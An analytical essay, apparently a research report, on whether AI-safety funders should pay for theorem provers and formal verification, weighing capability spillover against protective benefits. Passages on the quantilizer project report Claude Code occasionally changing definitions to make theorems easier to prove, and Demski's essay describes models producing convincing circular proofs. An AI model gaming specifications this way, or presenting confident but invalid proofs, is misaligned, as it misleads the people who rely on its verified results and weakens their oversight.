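These grants are small next to private investment. Axiom, a start-up building an AI mathematician, raised $200 million in a single round, according to Latent Space's podcast episode *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026). That is more than six times the size of the whole AI for Math Fund. When Rajarshi, of the University of Bonn, proposed stipends on AI safety grounds for people to write formal proofs as training data, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked why the work needed charitable money when Axiom and another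 company, Harmonic, were already working in Lean.

But the AI for Math Fund tries to choose neglected projects, and a missing dataset can matter more than you would expect from its price. The better the fund's managers are at finding such projects, the harder it is for them to claim that their grants make no difference to AI's abilities.

Test problems can help developers too. *November-December 2024 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, a newsletter, describes the case of FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very hard problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best models solved under 2% of them at first, and about a month later OpenAI reached 25%. Readers then noticed that a new draft of the FrontierMath paper, which *bruce's Shortform* dates to December 20, acknowledged OpenAI's support. OpenAI staff said they hadn't trained on the problems. But even without training on them, a company that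 can test its models on hard problems learns which of its training methods improve their reasoning. The newsletter's author feared that if automated mathematics never benefits guaranteed safe AI, OpenAI will have gained an achievement to boast about and the safety community will have "nothing in return".

Another reader of the LessWrong announcement worried that the fund's grants would turn mathematically minded people towards improving AI's abilities, and would mostly attract those who want to advance AI quickly without much reflection. According to *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, "droves" of academics are already considering jobs at frontier AI companies without having heard the basic arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe. The post's author thinks it would be much easier to talk them out of those jobs than to recruit them into safety research.

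AI companies would attract mathematicians even without the fund, and a grant could make them less likely to leave by giving them two years of money to improve proof-checking tools at a university. The fund made only 29 grants in its first round, so the effect is probably small either way, unless many of the people it trains later move to AI companies.

### Does skill at proofs carry over?

The worry about carry-over is older than the fund. *Is progress in ML-assisted theorem-proving beneficial?* responded to the opening of the Hoskinson Center for Formal Mathematics, led by the logician Jeremy Avigad. Its author wanted to believe in the centre's work and wrote that a definitely beneficial technical field "would be a first", but worried that mathematics looked like unusually good material for training a machine to think. The author argued that most text on the internet is rambling and imprecise,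 so a model that learns to predict it learns only a loose kind of thought. A formal proof, by contrast, cites exactly the results it depends on, and new results build on old ones. In the author's view, a model that learned to predict what follows from given assumptions would have learned to think like a mathematician. The author saw no way to rule out that such a system, sped up and running in many copies, could pursue goals in the real world.

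There is a more specific reason to expect carry-over to programming. The guaranteed-safe AI newsletter calls progress in automated mathematics a leading indicator of progress in automated software engineering, because of the Curry–Howard correspondence. This is a mathematical result that matches statements with types of program, and proofs with programs of those types. For instance, to prove in Lean that "A and B" implies "B and A", one writes a program that takes a pair and returns it the other way round:

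```
theorem and_swap_example (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨a, b⟩ => ⟨b, a⟩
```

The newsletter's author rightly admits that the argument is "a little cheeky", because proofs and programs can have the same form but take different skills to produce. Much of the difficulty in ordinary software is finding out what the customer wants, and proving theorems provides no practice at that.

Some investors are betting on carry-over. Messina's *$64M Seed Round for a Self-Improving AI Mathematician* describes Axiom's mission as building a self-improving, superintelligent reasoner, with an AI mathematician as the first step. If Axiom's plan works, premise 2 is true. But start-ups often promise more than they deliver, so the investors' bet is weak evidence that the plan will work.

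A participant in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a conversation with one of the earliest writers on AI risk, went further and thought that good theorem proving was only "a hair's breadth" from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. If so, a grant made today can speed up progress very little, because the companies' models already prove hard theorems and are therefore already close to AGI.

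The evidence that training on mathematics improves a model's other abilities is suggestive at best. The newsletter's author observed that AI's mathematical reasoning and software engineering seemed to be at similar levels. Practice at mathematics could have improved programming, but bigger models and more computing power could also have improved both. Claude's verified rewrite of zlib is clearer evidence of carry-over in the opposite direction, from general training to proofs. A more direct test would train one copy of a model on proofs and another on the same amount of other material, then compare them at programming and AI research. Even a strong result wouldn't settle whether to make a grant, because a model that becomes a better programmer by practising proofs can write safer software as well as more dangerous software.

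The AI researcher Alex Ray gave what was then a good reason to doubt premise 2. Ray thought theorem-proving work was unlikely to unlock a breakthrough towards AGI, because the systems of the day were more like AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, than like a machine that had read and understood all of mathematics. A program that only searches for moves in a formal game doesn't learn much about the world. Ray added that this optimism would fade if the field moved towards machines that read everything.

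Ray's argument still applies to a narrow search program, such as one that only handles yes-or-no conditions. But it no longer applies to provers as a group, because general-purpose language models now write many of the proofs and EPFL is building a tool to translate whole research papers. By Ray's reasoning, funders should now worry more about carry-over to other tasks. For example, researchers on the University of Cambridge grant hope to build mathematical symmetries into new kinds of neural network. A network with a built-in symmetry doesn't have to learn each form of the same pattern separately, which would be useful for many tasks besides proofs.

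### Programming and the speed of AI research

Carry-over is dangerous only if it makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. On LessWrong, a reader asked whether the fund might improve automated AI research and so hasten an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then do the same faster. The fund's defender replied that this was plausible, but that programming ability has the same effect and matters more. The defender also mentioned doubts about whether systems built on language models could produce an explosion of the traditional kind, but did not fully share those doubts.

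Funding a better prover would probably speed up AI research less than funding a better programming assistant. AI researchers spend much of their time writing code and running experiments, and comparatively little of it proving theorems.

But the comparison doesn't show that the prover is safe, and it is hard to reconcile with the case for funding provers. A safety-motivated funder wants AI that proves things because it could write secure software. If skill at proving has little to do with programming, provers may not bring that benefit. If the two are closely linked, as the newsletter's author believes, then a grant for provers also funds programming ability, with the risks that the defender conceded.

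The reader who worried about mathematicians doubted that the fund would matter much. They thought it might, at most, slightly speed up an inevitable development before Google DeepMind tried again and succeeded. This is the most common-sense reply to premise 3, but it also weakens the case for a grant's benefits, as the model below shows.

### Will the protection come in time?

Ray's main argument in favour of provers was that better ones would improve information security by making it easier to verify software and cryptographic algorithms. If enough of the world's software were secure, a defender would normally beat an attacker, and privacy would be the default everywhere. Ray judged a pure theorem prover less useful than AI that automates science and technology in general, but also less likely to cause a catastrophe. However, some plans for preventing dangerous AI involve watching its developers,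 and strong security for everyone could make things worse in that case, presumably because it would protect those developers too.

Somebody objected that better verification wouldn't by itself lead to a world where defence wins, because better provers won't help much in deciding what the specifications should require. Ray agreed that verification alone wasn't enough, and didn't know of any other way that good theorem proving would reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe.

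The two verified vehicles in DARPA's HACMS programme withstood expert attackers. This is good evidence for Ray's route, but it concerns narrow, carefully chosen properties rather than the behaviour of a highly capable AI. The reader who questioned Rajarshi's proposal drew the same distinction, saying the case for formal proofs sounded as if it was about the risks from AI being dumb, when the risk of human extinction comes mainly from AI being smart.

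Better provers might also affect AI risk through their use in safety research. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an essay by Abram Demski, describes asking the AI models of early 2025 for help with technical problems and getting plausible proofs that implicitly assumed what they were supposed to prove. Demski thought models were trained more to be convincing than to be correct. A company could one day ask an AI how to control much more powerful AI, get a convincing wrong answer, and act on it. A proof assistant would catch a circular proof immediately. Demski works on questions such as when one agent is justified in trusting another, and expected AI to be useful for them if it stopped inventing fake proofs. AI proofs have improved enormously since then, but someone still has to find the right definition of "trust".

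Much of the LessWrong argument was about whether such hopes should count at all. The reader who worried about mathematicians said guaranteed safe AI was so speculative that it basically didn't matter as an argument. A defender replied that closely related methods already provide assurance in practice, and that the alternatives are worse. The defender challenged critics to name a less speculative way of handling superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) that wasn't "pure hopium", and listed some unpromising candidates, including getting everyone to stop forever and asking AI to work out the answer.

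HACMS supports the claim about existing practice. But the weakness of the alternatives doesn't make guaranteed safe AI any more likely to work. A commenter on the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues thought the ambitious version was probably unworkable even with vast amounts of AI labour, though reasonable to explore as a moonshot. To approve code written by a powerful AI, for example, the world model would have to distinguish safe code from code with an undiscovered flaw, so it would already need to contain remarkable security expertise.

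Omohundro, one of the paper's co-authors, answers that the approach is "not optional", because people can easily fine-tune hundreds of millions of open-source AIs for cyberattacks, and testing the leading companies' models does nothing about that. This is a good argument for secure infrastructure. Omohundro also says that Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a formal proof of any safety property that a system really has. That overstates the theorem, which covers only statements that hold in every possible interpretation of the axioms. For example, a program could search for a contradiction in the standard axioms of mathematics and sound an alarm if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the alarm will never sound, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem those axioms can't prove that it won't. Few engineers will meet such a program. They are much more likely to face a proof that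 exists but is too long to find, or one about a model of the system that leaves something out.

One sceptic on LessWrong proposed, as a compromise, building safety guarantees "into which you can plug in AI capabilities once they arise anyway". Someone replied that this is the goal of guaranteed safe AI, but that reaching it first requires some non-trivial advances in AI. ARIA moved to a position close to the sceptic's when it cancelled its machine-learning grant and shifted the money to tools.

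### A model with invented numbers

The defender of the fund asked for a specific model, and a very simple one is enough to show where the disagreement lies. Suppose a grant brings protective tools forward by $s$ months, and each of those months is worth $a$. It also brings risky abilities forward by $c$ months, each of which costs $b$. The funder should make the grant if

$$as > bc, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{s}{c} > \frac{b}{a}.$$

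Let $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, so that a month of extra danger does twice as much harm as a month of extra protection does good. These numbers, like those in the examples below, are invented. Suppose a grant for a better prover brings protective tools forward by three months and risky abilities by two. The benefit is $3a = 6$ and the harm is $2b = 8$, so the funder should refuse. If the grant brought risky abilities forward by only one month, the harm would be 4 and the funder should make the grant.

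Readers of *Anti-Slop Interventions?* argued about almost exactly this ratio. Demski had suggested that people who care about safety should help make AI's reasoning more reliable, even though this would probably also speed up AI in general. One sympathetic reader imagined gaining three days of abilities that help safety research for each day of dangerous ones. A critic thought the ratio was one to one. In the critic's view, dangerous AI mainly lacks the ability to form correct, coherent understandings of complicated subjects, and safety researchers want their AI assistants to have the same ability. With $a = 2$ and $b = 4$, the ratio has to exceed 2, so the sympathetic reader would fund the work and the critic wouldn't.

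The critic had a neat way of explaining why one to one isn't good enough. Suppose protective tools would arrive in month $P$ and dangerous systems in month $D$. After the grant, the time between them is

$$(D - c) - (P - s) = (D - P) + (s - c).$$

If $s = c$, this is the same as before, except that everything happens sooner. Safety researchers who only want better AI assistants could wait six months for them, and would then have no more time to prepare than if they had sped up progress.

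Demski answered in part that counting months leaves out the benefits of more reliable AI. The companies are racing ahead anyway, and more reliable AI should help them make fewer mistakes along the way. Demski compares this to giving a reckless teenager near a cliff magic shoes that make the wearer faster but also more alert and wiser. In the model, more reliable AI increases $c$ but reduces $b$, because each month of powerful AI is less dangerous when the AI gives sound advice. Provers could have this benefit if AI companies used them to check their own safety research, but it would be small if most of that research never took the form of theorems or if the companies ignored the results. Demski concedes that if the leading companies don't care about their own AI's advice on whether it is safe to proceed, sharing almost any useful insight with them is a bad idea.

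The months in the model should be averages over possible outcomes, including unlikely breakthroughs. Suppose a grant for a new kind of neural network usually has no effect on dangerous AI, but has a 1% chance of bringing it forward by five years. That adds 0.6 months to $c$, which counts 2.4 against the grant. A funder who considered only the usual outcome would miss this risk.

### "It will happen anyway"

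People who defend grants for provers often rely on the companies. If Axiom or Google DeepMind would build the prover regardless, the grant can't do much harm. This is correct, but the grant can't do much good either. Suppose the companies would have done 90% of the work anyway. Both $s$ and $c$ fall to a tenth of what they were. More generally, if a fraction $k$ of the effect is really due to the grant, its net value is

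$$a(ks) - b(kc) = k(as - bc).$$

$k$ shrinks a grant's effect, good or harmful, without changing its sign. A good grant still costs the same, so the funder could probably have done more with the money elsewhere. The critic of Demski's essay made the same point about better reasoning in AI, arguing that if it has to come on the way to superintelligence, its harms and benefits will come too, so safety researchers might as well leave it to others and do something else useful.

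The answer changes only if AI companies would do one part of the work and not the other. Suppose no AI company would build a tool that helps a small water company check the specification of its pump controls, because the tool's customers have little money and it wouldn't improve a general-purpose model. The grant would then bring the tool forward by the full three months and risky abilities by a fifth of a month.

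| Invented case, with $a = 2$ and $b = 4$ | $s$ | $c$ | Benefit | Cost | Fund it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A better prover that companies wouldn't build | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 | No |
| The same prover, if companies would do 90% of the work | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| A specification checker that companies wouldn't build | 3 | 0.2 | 6 | 0.8 | Yes |

The worst case is the reverse, where companies would build the protective tool themselves but the grant adds a training method they would have missed. Then $s$ shrinks but $c$ doesn't. With the numbers for the better prover, the benefit falls to 0.6 and the harm stays at 8. So a funder has to ask separately how much of the protection and how much of the risk would have come about without the grant. The AI for Math Fund's rule of choosing neglected projects covers only whether the project as a whole would have happened.

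Nobody has good estimates of these quantities, and reasonable people could disagree about $b$ by a factor of a hundred. Some grants can be compared despite that disagreement. Judging by private investment, companies are eager to build stronger provers, so a grant for another one adds little protection that wouldn't have come anyway. They have less reason to audit a water company's specifications. A funder can refuse to pay for a prover, as some safety grantmakers have, or pay for one and try to reduce $c$ directly, as ARIA planned to do by keeping the prover and the ideas behind it secure.

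## Which safety grantmakers have held back, and what reasons have they given?

None of the best-known funders of work on AI risk appears to have publicly refused a theorem-proving or autoformalization project, whether for fear of speeding up AI or for any other reason. They have funded very little of this work, and their published rules suggest some possible reasons. Their few grants for formal methods have gone mostly to people who want to use provers rather than build better ones.

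### What the funders publish

Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest of these funders. The Long-Term Future Fund makes smaller grants, often to individuals. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Manifund is a website where "regrantors", people with a budget from other donors, choose projects to support.

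These funders mostly publish what they accept. When Manifund announced its regranting programme, it promised to publish every grant with the regrantor's name and reasons. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 146 grants from April 2025 to June 2026. Judging by their titles, none paid for a prover or for autoformalization. The closest is a $2,000 grant for seminars on guaranteed safe AI, made by Ryan Kidd, co-director of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. The list leaves out projects that no regrantor backed, so it can't show whether anyone considered a prover and decided against it.

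The Long-Term Future Fund has come closest to publishing refusals. It described nine grants that it had narrowly accepted or rejected, without saying which were which, and changed the details to protect the applicants. The nine include a book on international law and a study of whether language models understand their own situation, but nothing on theorem proving. Because the list covers only borderline cases, it would leave out any project that the fund thought clearly harmful.

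### Rules that could count against a prover

Kidd has published the funding rule most relevant to provers, though without mentioning them. By early 2025, Kidd's priorities as a regrantor included neglected projects with a "good safety/capabilities trade-off", meaning research that may not make money soon but makes AI in general safer. A general-purpose prover would probably do badly by this standard, because companies want it and it may strengthen AI's reasoning, while a tool for auditing specifications would do better.

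The rule allows for some risk. Kidd paid for a weekend AI safety engineering course in Australia despite "some concern" that its graduates would make AI more capable, and recommended choosing students partly for their values.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas, which did not include theorem proving or formal verification. Open Philanthropy explained that the list favoured areas its evaluators knew, that it wasn't a ranking by importance, and that some money would go to work outside it, so the omission was not a refusal. The call sets no limit on capability gains, but it requires projects to study large language models or produce insights that could plausibly transfer to them. A team verifying a firewall would find that requirement difficult to meet.

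In its longer guide to the same call, Coefficient Giving invites "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence, which might include a proposal for guaranteed safe AI. But it sets a high bar for them. It says the area has failed to make clear progress, especially towards methods that could compete with today's language models on computing efficiency, and that it "may lack the expertise" to pick out the useful proposals. These doubts are about whether such research will work and whether the funder can judge it, not about spillover.

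The strictest advice came from *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a 2022 series of posts by researchers connected with the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. It called for "minimal capabilities externalities", arguing that safety researchers should avoid advancing capabilities in the name of safety because a field whose work makes AI stronger can't safely grow. A general prover would be hard to defend under this rule. But none of the funders above appears to have made the rule a condition of its grants, and some safety researchers thought that avoiding all work that advances capabilities would be a bad idea.

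When this advice was given, a safety team that wanted a strong prover would have had to help build one. Now it can subscribe to a frontier model for a couple of hundred dollars a month, so it can use a prover without helping to improve provers.

### A mathematician, a subscription and some old theorems

In 2026 a mathematician who had completed MATS asked donors on Manifund for between $7,000 and $30,000 to put existing AI safety theory into Lean. One candidate is the quantilizer, an idea from an early AI safety organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An ordinary optimiser takes the best action it can find, even if that action is bizarre. A quantilizer starts from a trusted source of actions, such as what a person might do, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$ of them.

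Suppose the trusted source takes action $a$ with probability $\gamma(a)$. The quantilizer then takes it with probability $p(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the harm that action $a$ does, it follows that

$$\sum_a p(a)\,c(a) \ \le\ \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

With $q = 1/10$, the quantilizer does at most ten times as much harm on average as the trusted source, whatever the harm is.

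The applicant would write the definitions and theorem statements by hand and let AI write most of the proofs. A program called Comparator would then check that the AI had proved those exact statements. The applicant had seen Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. In this project, an AI could define a quantilizer as anything that satisfies $p(a) \le \gamma(a)/q$. The theorem would follow almost immediately, but a system that only copied the trusted source would count as a quantilizer.

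The applicant also plans to include "sanity check" lemmas. One such lemma could be that if the trusted source takes the single best action with probability at least $q$, the quantilizer always takes it. The copying system doesn't always take that action, so nobody could prove this lemma from the altered definition.

The application acknowledges that theoretical AI safety mainly lacks good definitions and conjectures, not proofs, and that nobody has a good mathematical definition of "safe". The quantilizer theorem illustrates the problem because it is reassuring only if the trusted source is nearly harmless, which the theorem can't establish.

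This project would use provers without changing them. Its minimum budget is $3,500 a month for two months, including $3,000 for salary and $200 for AI. By August 2026, grantmaking.ai, a new safety funder, had offered $15,000, according to its Manifund account. The offer was still pending, and no reason for it is listed there.

### Two grants that also build something

The same account shows $17,800 for a project in which several frontier models suggest theorems about language models and prove them in Lean. According to Manifund's *Formally verified autoresearch for theoretical mech interp*, the first question is how many attention heads (the parts of a model that move information between words) a model needs to compute a given yes-or-no function of its inputs. The team hopes answers to such questions will eventually help people trace what a model does internally. It wants machine-checked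 proofs because errors build up in long derivations and human reviewers miss them.

The project will publish the software that coordinates the models. The team is adapting it from an agent built by Numina, the nonprofit that XTX supports. Better coordination could make existing models better provers for anyone who uses the software, so this grant pays for a small improvement in provers as well as for their use. The team worries most that the models will need so much expert guidance that they save no time. Results about single components may also fail to combine into a theory of a whole model.

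Mirco Giacobbe, a computer scientist at the University of Birmingham, received a larger grant in 2025. Giacobbe's Manifund transactions show $128,000 for "Formal Certification Technologies for AI Safety", a project on systems whose behaviour is partly random. Giacobbe's group uses methods such as the supermartingale certificate, which gives each state of the system a score that never rises on average and is high wherever the system is unsafe.

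Suppose a robot is three steps from its charger, and the edge of a loading dock is seven steps further out. Each move takes the robot one step towards the charger with probability 2/3 and one step away with probability 1/3, and it stops when it reaches the charger. Give the robot a score of $2^d$ when it is $d$ steps from the charger. The average score after the next move is

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot 2^{d-1} + \tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 2^{d+1} = 2^d,$$

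so it never rises. The score starts at $2^3 = 8$ and would be $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ at the edge. If the chance of reaching the edge were more than 8/1,024, the average score would have to exceed 8, so the robot goes over with probability at most 1/128.

Finding a suitable score for a complicated machine is hard, so Giacobbe's group trains a neural network to propose one and then checks it. The network is a prover in a narrow sense, because it produces a proof about one machine and would be useless for proving anything else, so the risk of spillover looks small.

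This grant is weak evidence of what safety donors think of formal verification. Manifund's *Developing the software infrastructure to make AI systems safe, with formal guarantees* explains that payments on two of the team's existing grants were late. The new money would let Zeroth Research, the nonprofit that Giacobbe runs, pay its staff on time. The team already had £1,168,007 from ARIA. The donor isn't named, and the grant doesn't appear in Manifund's list of regrants.

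### The largest grant

Coefficient Giving's biggest grant for technical AI safety is partly a bet on AI mathematics. In July 2026 it committed $160 million to Resolution, a new nonprofit whose founders came from the UK's AI Security Institute and from Timaeus, a group that applies pure mathematics to how neural networks learn. Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) quotes the funder's chief executive, Alexander Berger, on the grant's record size. Safety regrantors had already backed this kind of mathematics in 2023, when Kidd and three others gave Timaeus its first $143,000, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026).

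Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says the money will pay for staff, AI model use and small or medium-sized experiments, with "no large training runs". Resolution therefore plans to use other people's provers on a large scale. In its launch announcement, Resolution argues that automated research produces a lot of false progress, which proofs help to filter out. It hopes to prove, for example, that under certain assumptions a method of training AI makes unsafe behaviour rare if training continues long enough. It doesn't expect to prove this for real neural networks, and it says that even a formal proof would always leave room for another experiment.

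Resolution will review its work for possible misuse before publishing, which suggests some concern about spillover. But it also plans to collect data on how experienced researchers judge ideas, so that models can learn to do the same. Knowing which theorems are worth proving would help an AI with almost any kind of research. If the plan works, it could add more to general capabilities than a few Lean proofs of old theorems would. Resolution's stated reasons for these plans may differ from Coefficient Giving's.

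### Four explanations for the missing grants

Safety grantmakers may have avoided provers because they fear spillover, doubt that proofs reduce AI risk, expect others to pay, or received few applications. Each explanation predicts a different set of responses from a funder who receives two good applications, one to build a better prover and the other to use an existing prover for safety research.

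| Explanation | Fund the better prover? | Fund the use of an existing one? | What could change a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of spillover | No | Yes | Evidence that the gains won't carry over, or a way to contain them |
| Doubt that proofs help | No | No | A useful proof about a real AI system |
| Others will pay | No | Only if nobody else will | Proof that other funders have declined |
| Lack of applicants | Yes | Yes | Nothing to change |

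The public grants mostly go to people who use provers, which is consistent with both fear of spillover and the belief that others will pay. A general doubt about proofs is hard to reconcile with the grant to Resolution or with older grants. The Long-Term Future Fund (2019) supported work on "provable claims" about what particular AI systems can and can't do. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists a grant to the University of Texas at Austin for research on AI safety and computational complexity. A funder could still value mathematics about AI but doubt that verified software would do much to prevent an AI catastrophe.

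Decent evidence suggests that safety grantmakers care about who else would fund a project. Kidd regularly asks applicants where else they have applied, and told one that the project was so obviously useful that venture capitalists should fund it. Someone building a prover could also go to the AI for Math Fund or to investors. Someone working on verification could go to ARIA, which has funded 15 small projects on mathematics for safe AI, including one on hardware with Giacobbe. In a comment about PhD funding in the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), a fund manager gives another reason for caution. When applicants have many other sources of money, those who come to the fund are disproportionately people the other funders turned down.

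A lack of applicants alone could explain the gap. Suppose a fund accepts one application in five and has no objection to provers. The chance that it funds no prover teams is $0.8^3$, or about 51%, if three apply, but only about 1% if twenty apply. Knowing the number of applications would therefore help a lot in explaining the gap, but none of these funders appears to have published it. Even a low number would be ambiguous, because some teams may decide not to apply after reading about capability trade-offs.

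Rejection letters could settle some of this, but applicants have little reason to publish them, and funders may withhold them to protect applicants. Some grants are private too. In its 2021 report, the Long-Term Future Fund says it can pass applications to donors who don't require public reports, and that it had referred two, worth $120,000 in total, to private funders. Without naming applicants, a fund could publish how many prover projects it had considered, how many it had refused, and whether spillover alone would have been enough to refuse them.

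## What can a safety funder still add when AI companies' models prove hard theorems?

AI companies' models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century, so a safety-motivated funder can probably add little by paying for another prover. It can add more by paying people to decide what is worth proving and to check what the companies have proved.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. An independent group of mathematicians advised the company on the release, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. About 45% of the papers came with Lean code, as Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena.

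On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported finding a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

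### Proofs about 123 software libraries

The result closest to what safety funders hope for came on 22 October, in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Working with Theorem, a verification company, Anthropic used Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

The specifications came from fuzz tests. A fuzz test is a small program that feeds a library huge numbers of machine-generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project runs such tests on open-source software. The team took 239 of them and turned each into a theorem. If $P$ is the compiled test program and $|x|$ the size of an input $x$, the theorem is

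$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } |x| < 64\text{ MB}: \quad P \text{ exits normally on } x,$$

which means without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Suppose a library crashes only when a four-byte length field holds one particular value. A test that fills the field at random hits that value about once in 4.3 billion tries. A proof has to cover it, so nobody can finish the proof until somebody fixes the bug.

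The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), and the kernel of Rocq, another proof assistant, checked the results. OpenNET's Russian news item *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports about 180 million lines of proofs. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

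The theorems apply only to a model of Linux on a RISC-V processor, running a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory. They cover only the chosen tests, so an image library that always returned a blank picture would pass unless the test included an assertion about the picture. Where Claude had to patch the code first, the proof helps users only after the library's maintainers adopt the patch.

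According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for the format. This theorem could be stated because people had already written the standard.

No outside funder seems to have paid for any of this. EconoTimes describes it as a project of the two companies and mentions no grant. Other companies are already working to overcome the project's limits. Eight days later, the security firms Zellic and V12 published a proof about a complete program for x86 processors, which are much more widely used than RISC-V processors but harder to model. Leip (2026) believes it is the first published proof of its kind (*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*).

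### Less to gain from a prover, and less to fear

ARIA judged in 2025 that many of the abilities it wanted would arrive anyway. That now looks right for software, though proofs about software libraries are little evidence about controllers for power grids. The AI for Math Fund wanted more mathematics sooner and is getting it, though others are paying for most of it. DARPA wanted the United States to stay ahead, and two American companies have produced the most striking results.

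Using a prover has also become cheap. In August OpenAI published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. By programmer Simon Willison's reading (2026), each solution cost less than $2,000 at OpenAI's prices for an existing model. At $2,000 per attempt, a million-dollar grant would buy 500 attempts. Willison points out that OpenAI didn't disclose how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success, so a solution could cost much more than an attempt.

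Building a prover is still expensive. A grantee with $1 million would be competing with the leading AI companies and with Axiom, which raised $200 million in one round. In the simple funding model, both the benefit and the harm of such a grant shrink towards zero.

There are exceptions, mostly harmful ones. A grantee could find a training method that the companies would have missed. A grantee could also publish a strong prover's weights, which would free outside researchers from depending on a company but would also let anyone use the prover without a company watching for misuse. A funder who thinks "the companies have already done this" should still consider these cases.

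### Checking what a theorem means

According to Xena, about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code (13%) have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. For example, one paper claims a full proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed that the code in these cases stated the main result.

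The same gap appears in OpenAI's early December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. OpenAI found a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, whereas the papers claim that there are infinitely many.

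Even when the code does state the main result, somebody has to read the statement. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

$$\text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c, n \text{ with } n \ge 3: \quad a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. People usually notice this kind of mistake because no prover can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous because a prover can prove it without exposing the mistake.

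Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups shows how hard it can be to check a formal statement by reading it. These groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and the theorem gives a complete list of them. In Axiom's version, the list depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 "sporadic" groups, which fit no general pattern. He considers the existence of a proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right.

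That evidence counts only against definitions that are too narrow. If a wrong definition had left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom couldn't have proved it. But if a definition were too loose, the list would include things that don't belong, and the theorem would be easier to prove.

A funder can make this job smaller by paying for Mathlib, where human experts check the definitions. The Riemann proof depends directly only on Mathlib, according to the announcement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026). Mathlib already has the zeta function $\zeta$, so a reader only has to check something like

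$$\text{if } \zeta(s) = 0 \text{ and } s \notin \{-2, -4, -6, \dots\}, \text{ then } \operatorname{Re}(s) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Stating the Hodge conjecture currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code beyond what Mathlib already contains. Once experts have reviewed those definitions and added them to Mathlib, every later project can use them. A company that wants one theorem has little reason to do that work for everyone else.

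### Checking that doesn't depend on the company

A company also can't independently check its own results. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the nonprofit behind Lean and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed Alpöge's proof the day after the announcement. Alex Gerko donated to Lean and Mathlib to help mathematics, but his donation also helped pay for institutions that could check an AI company's most famous result within a day.

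The checkers ran several different proof-checking programs. This is a sensible precaution, since Lean's creator published an account in August of a "soundness bug" in Lean's kernel, an error that could let it accept an invalid proof.

Reviewers can also lose independence because they need the company's hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, Buzzard's computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent Buzzard access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A funder could probably rent such a machine for weeks for a few thousand dollars.

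Software security is short of people to review and fix the flaws that AI finds. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models found over 29,000 possible security flaws in important open-source projects in six months, but the company's staff could review only about 6,000. At that rate, the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years, and the models keep finding more. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that ask for them. Paying for more scans would add to the backlog, so a donor would help more by paying reviewers and maintainers to reduce it.

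Anthropic has invited outsiders to verify the 123-library work too. It is publishing the specifications it couldn't prove, along with proofs for the programs that needed no changes. Someone will also have to keep the proofs up to date. They concern compiled code, which changes with almost every release, so a proof for one version may not apply to the next. Claude can probably redo most of the proofs, but volunteer maintainers may not be able to afford to use it.

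### Specifications that nobody has written

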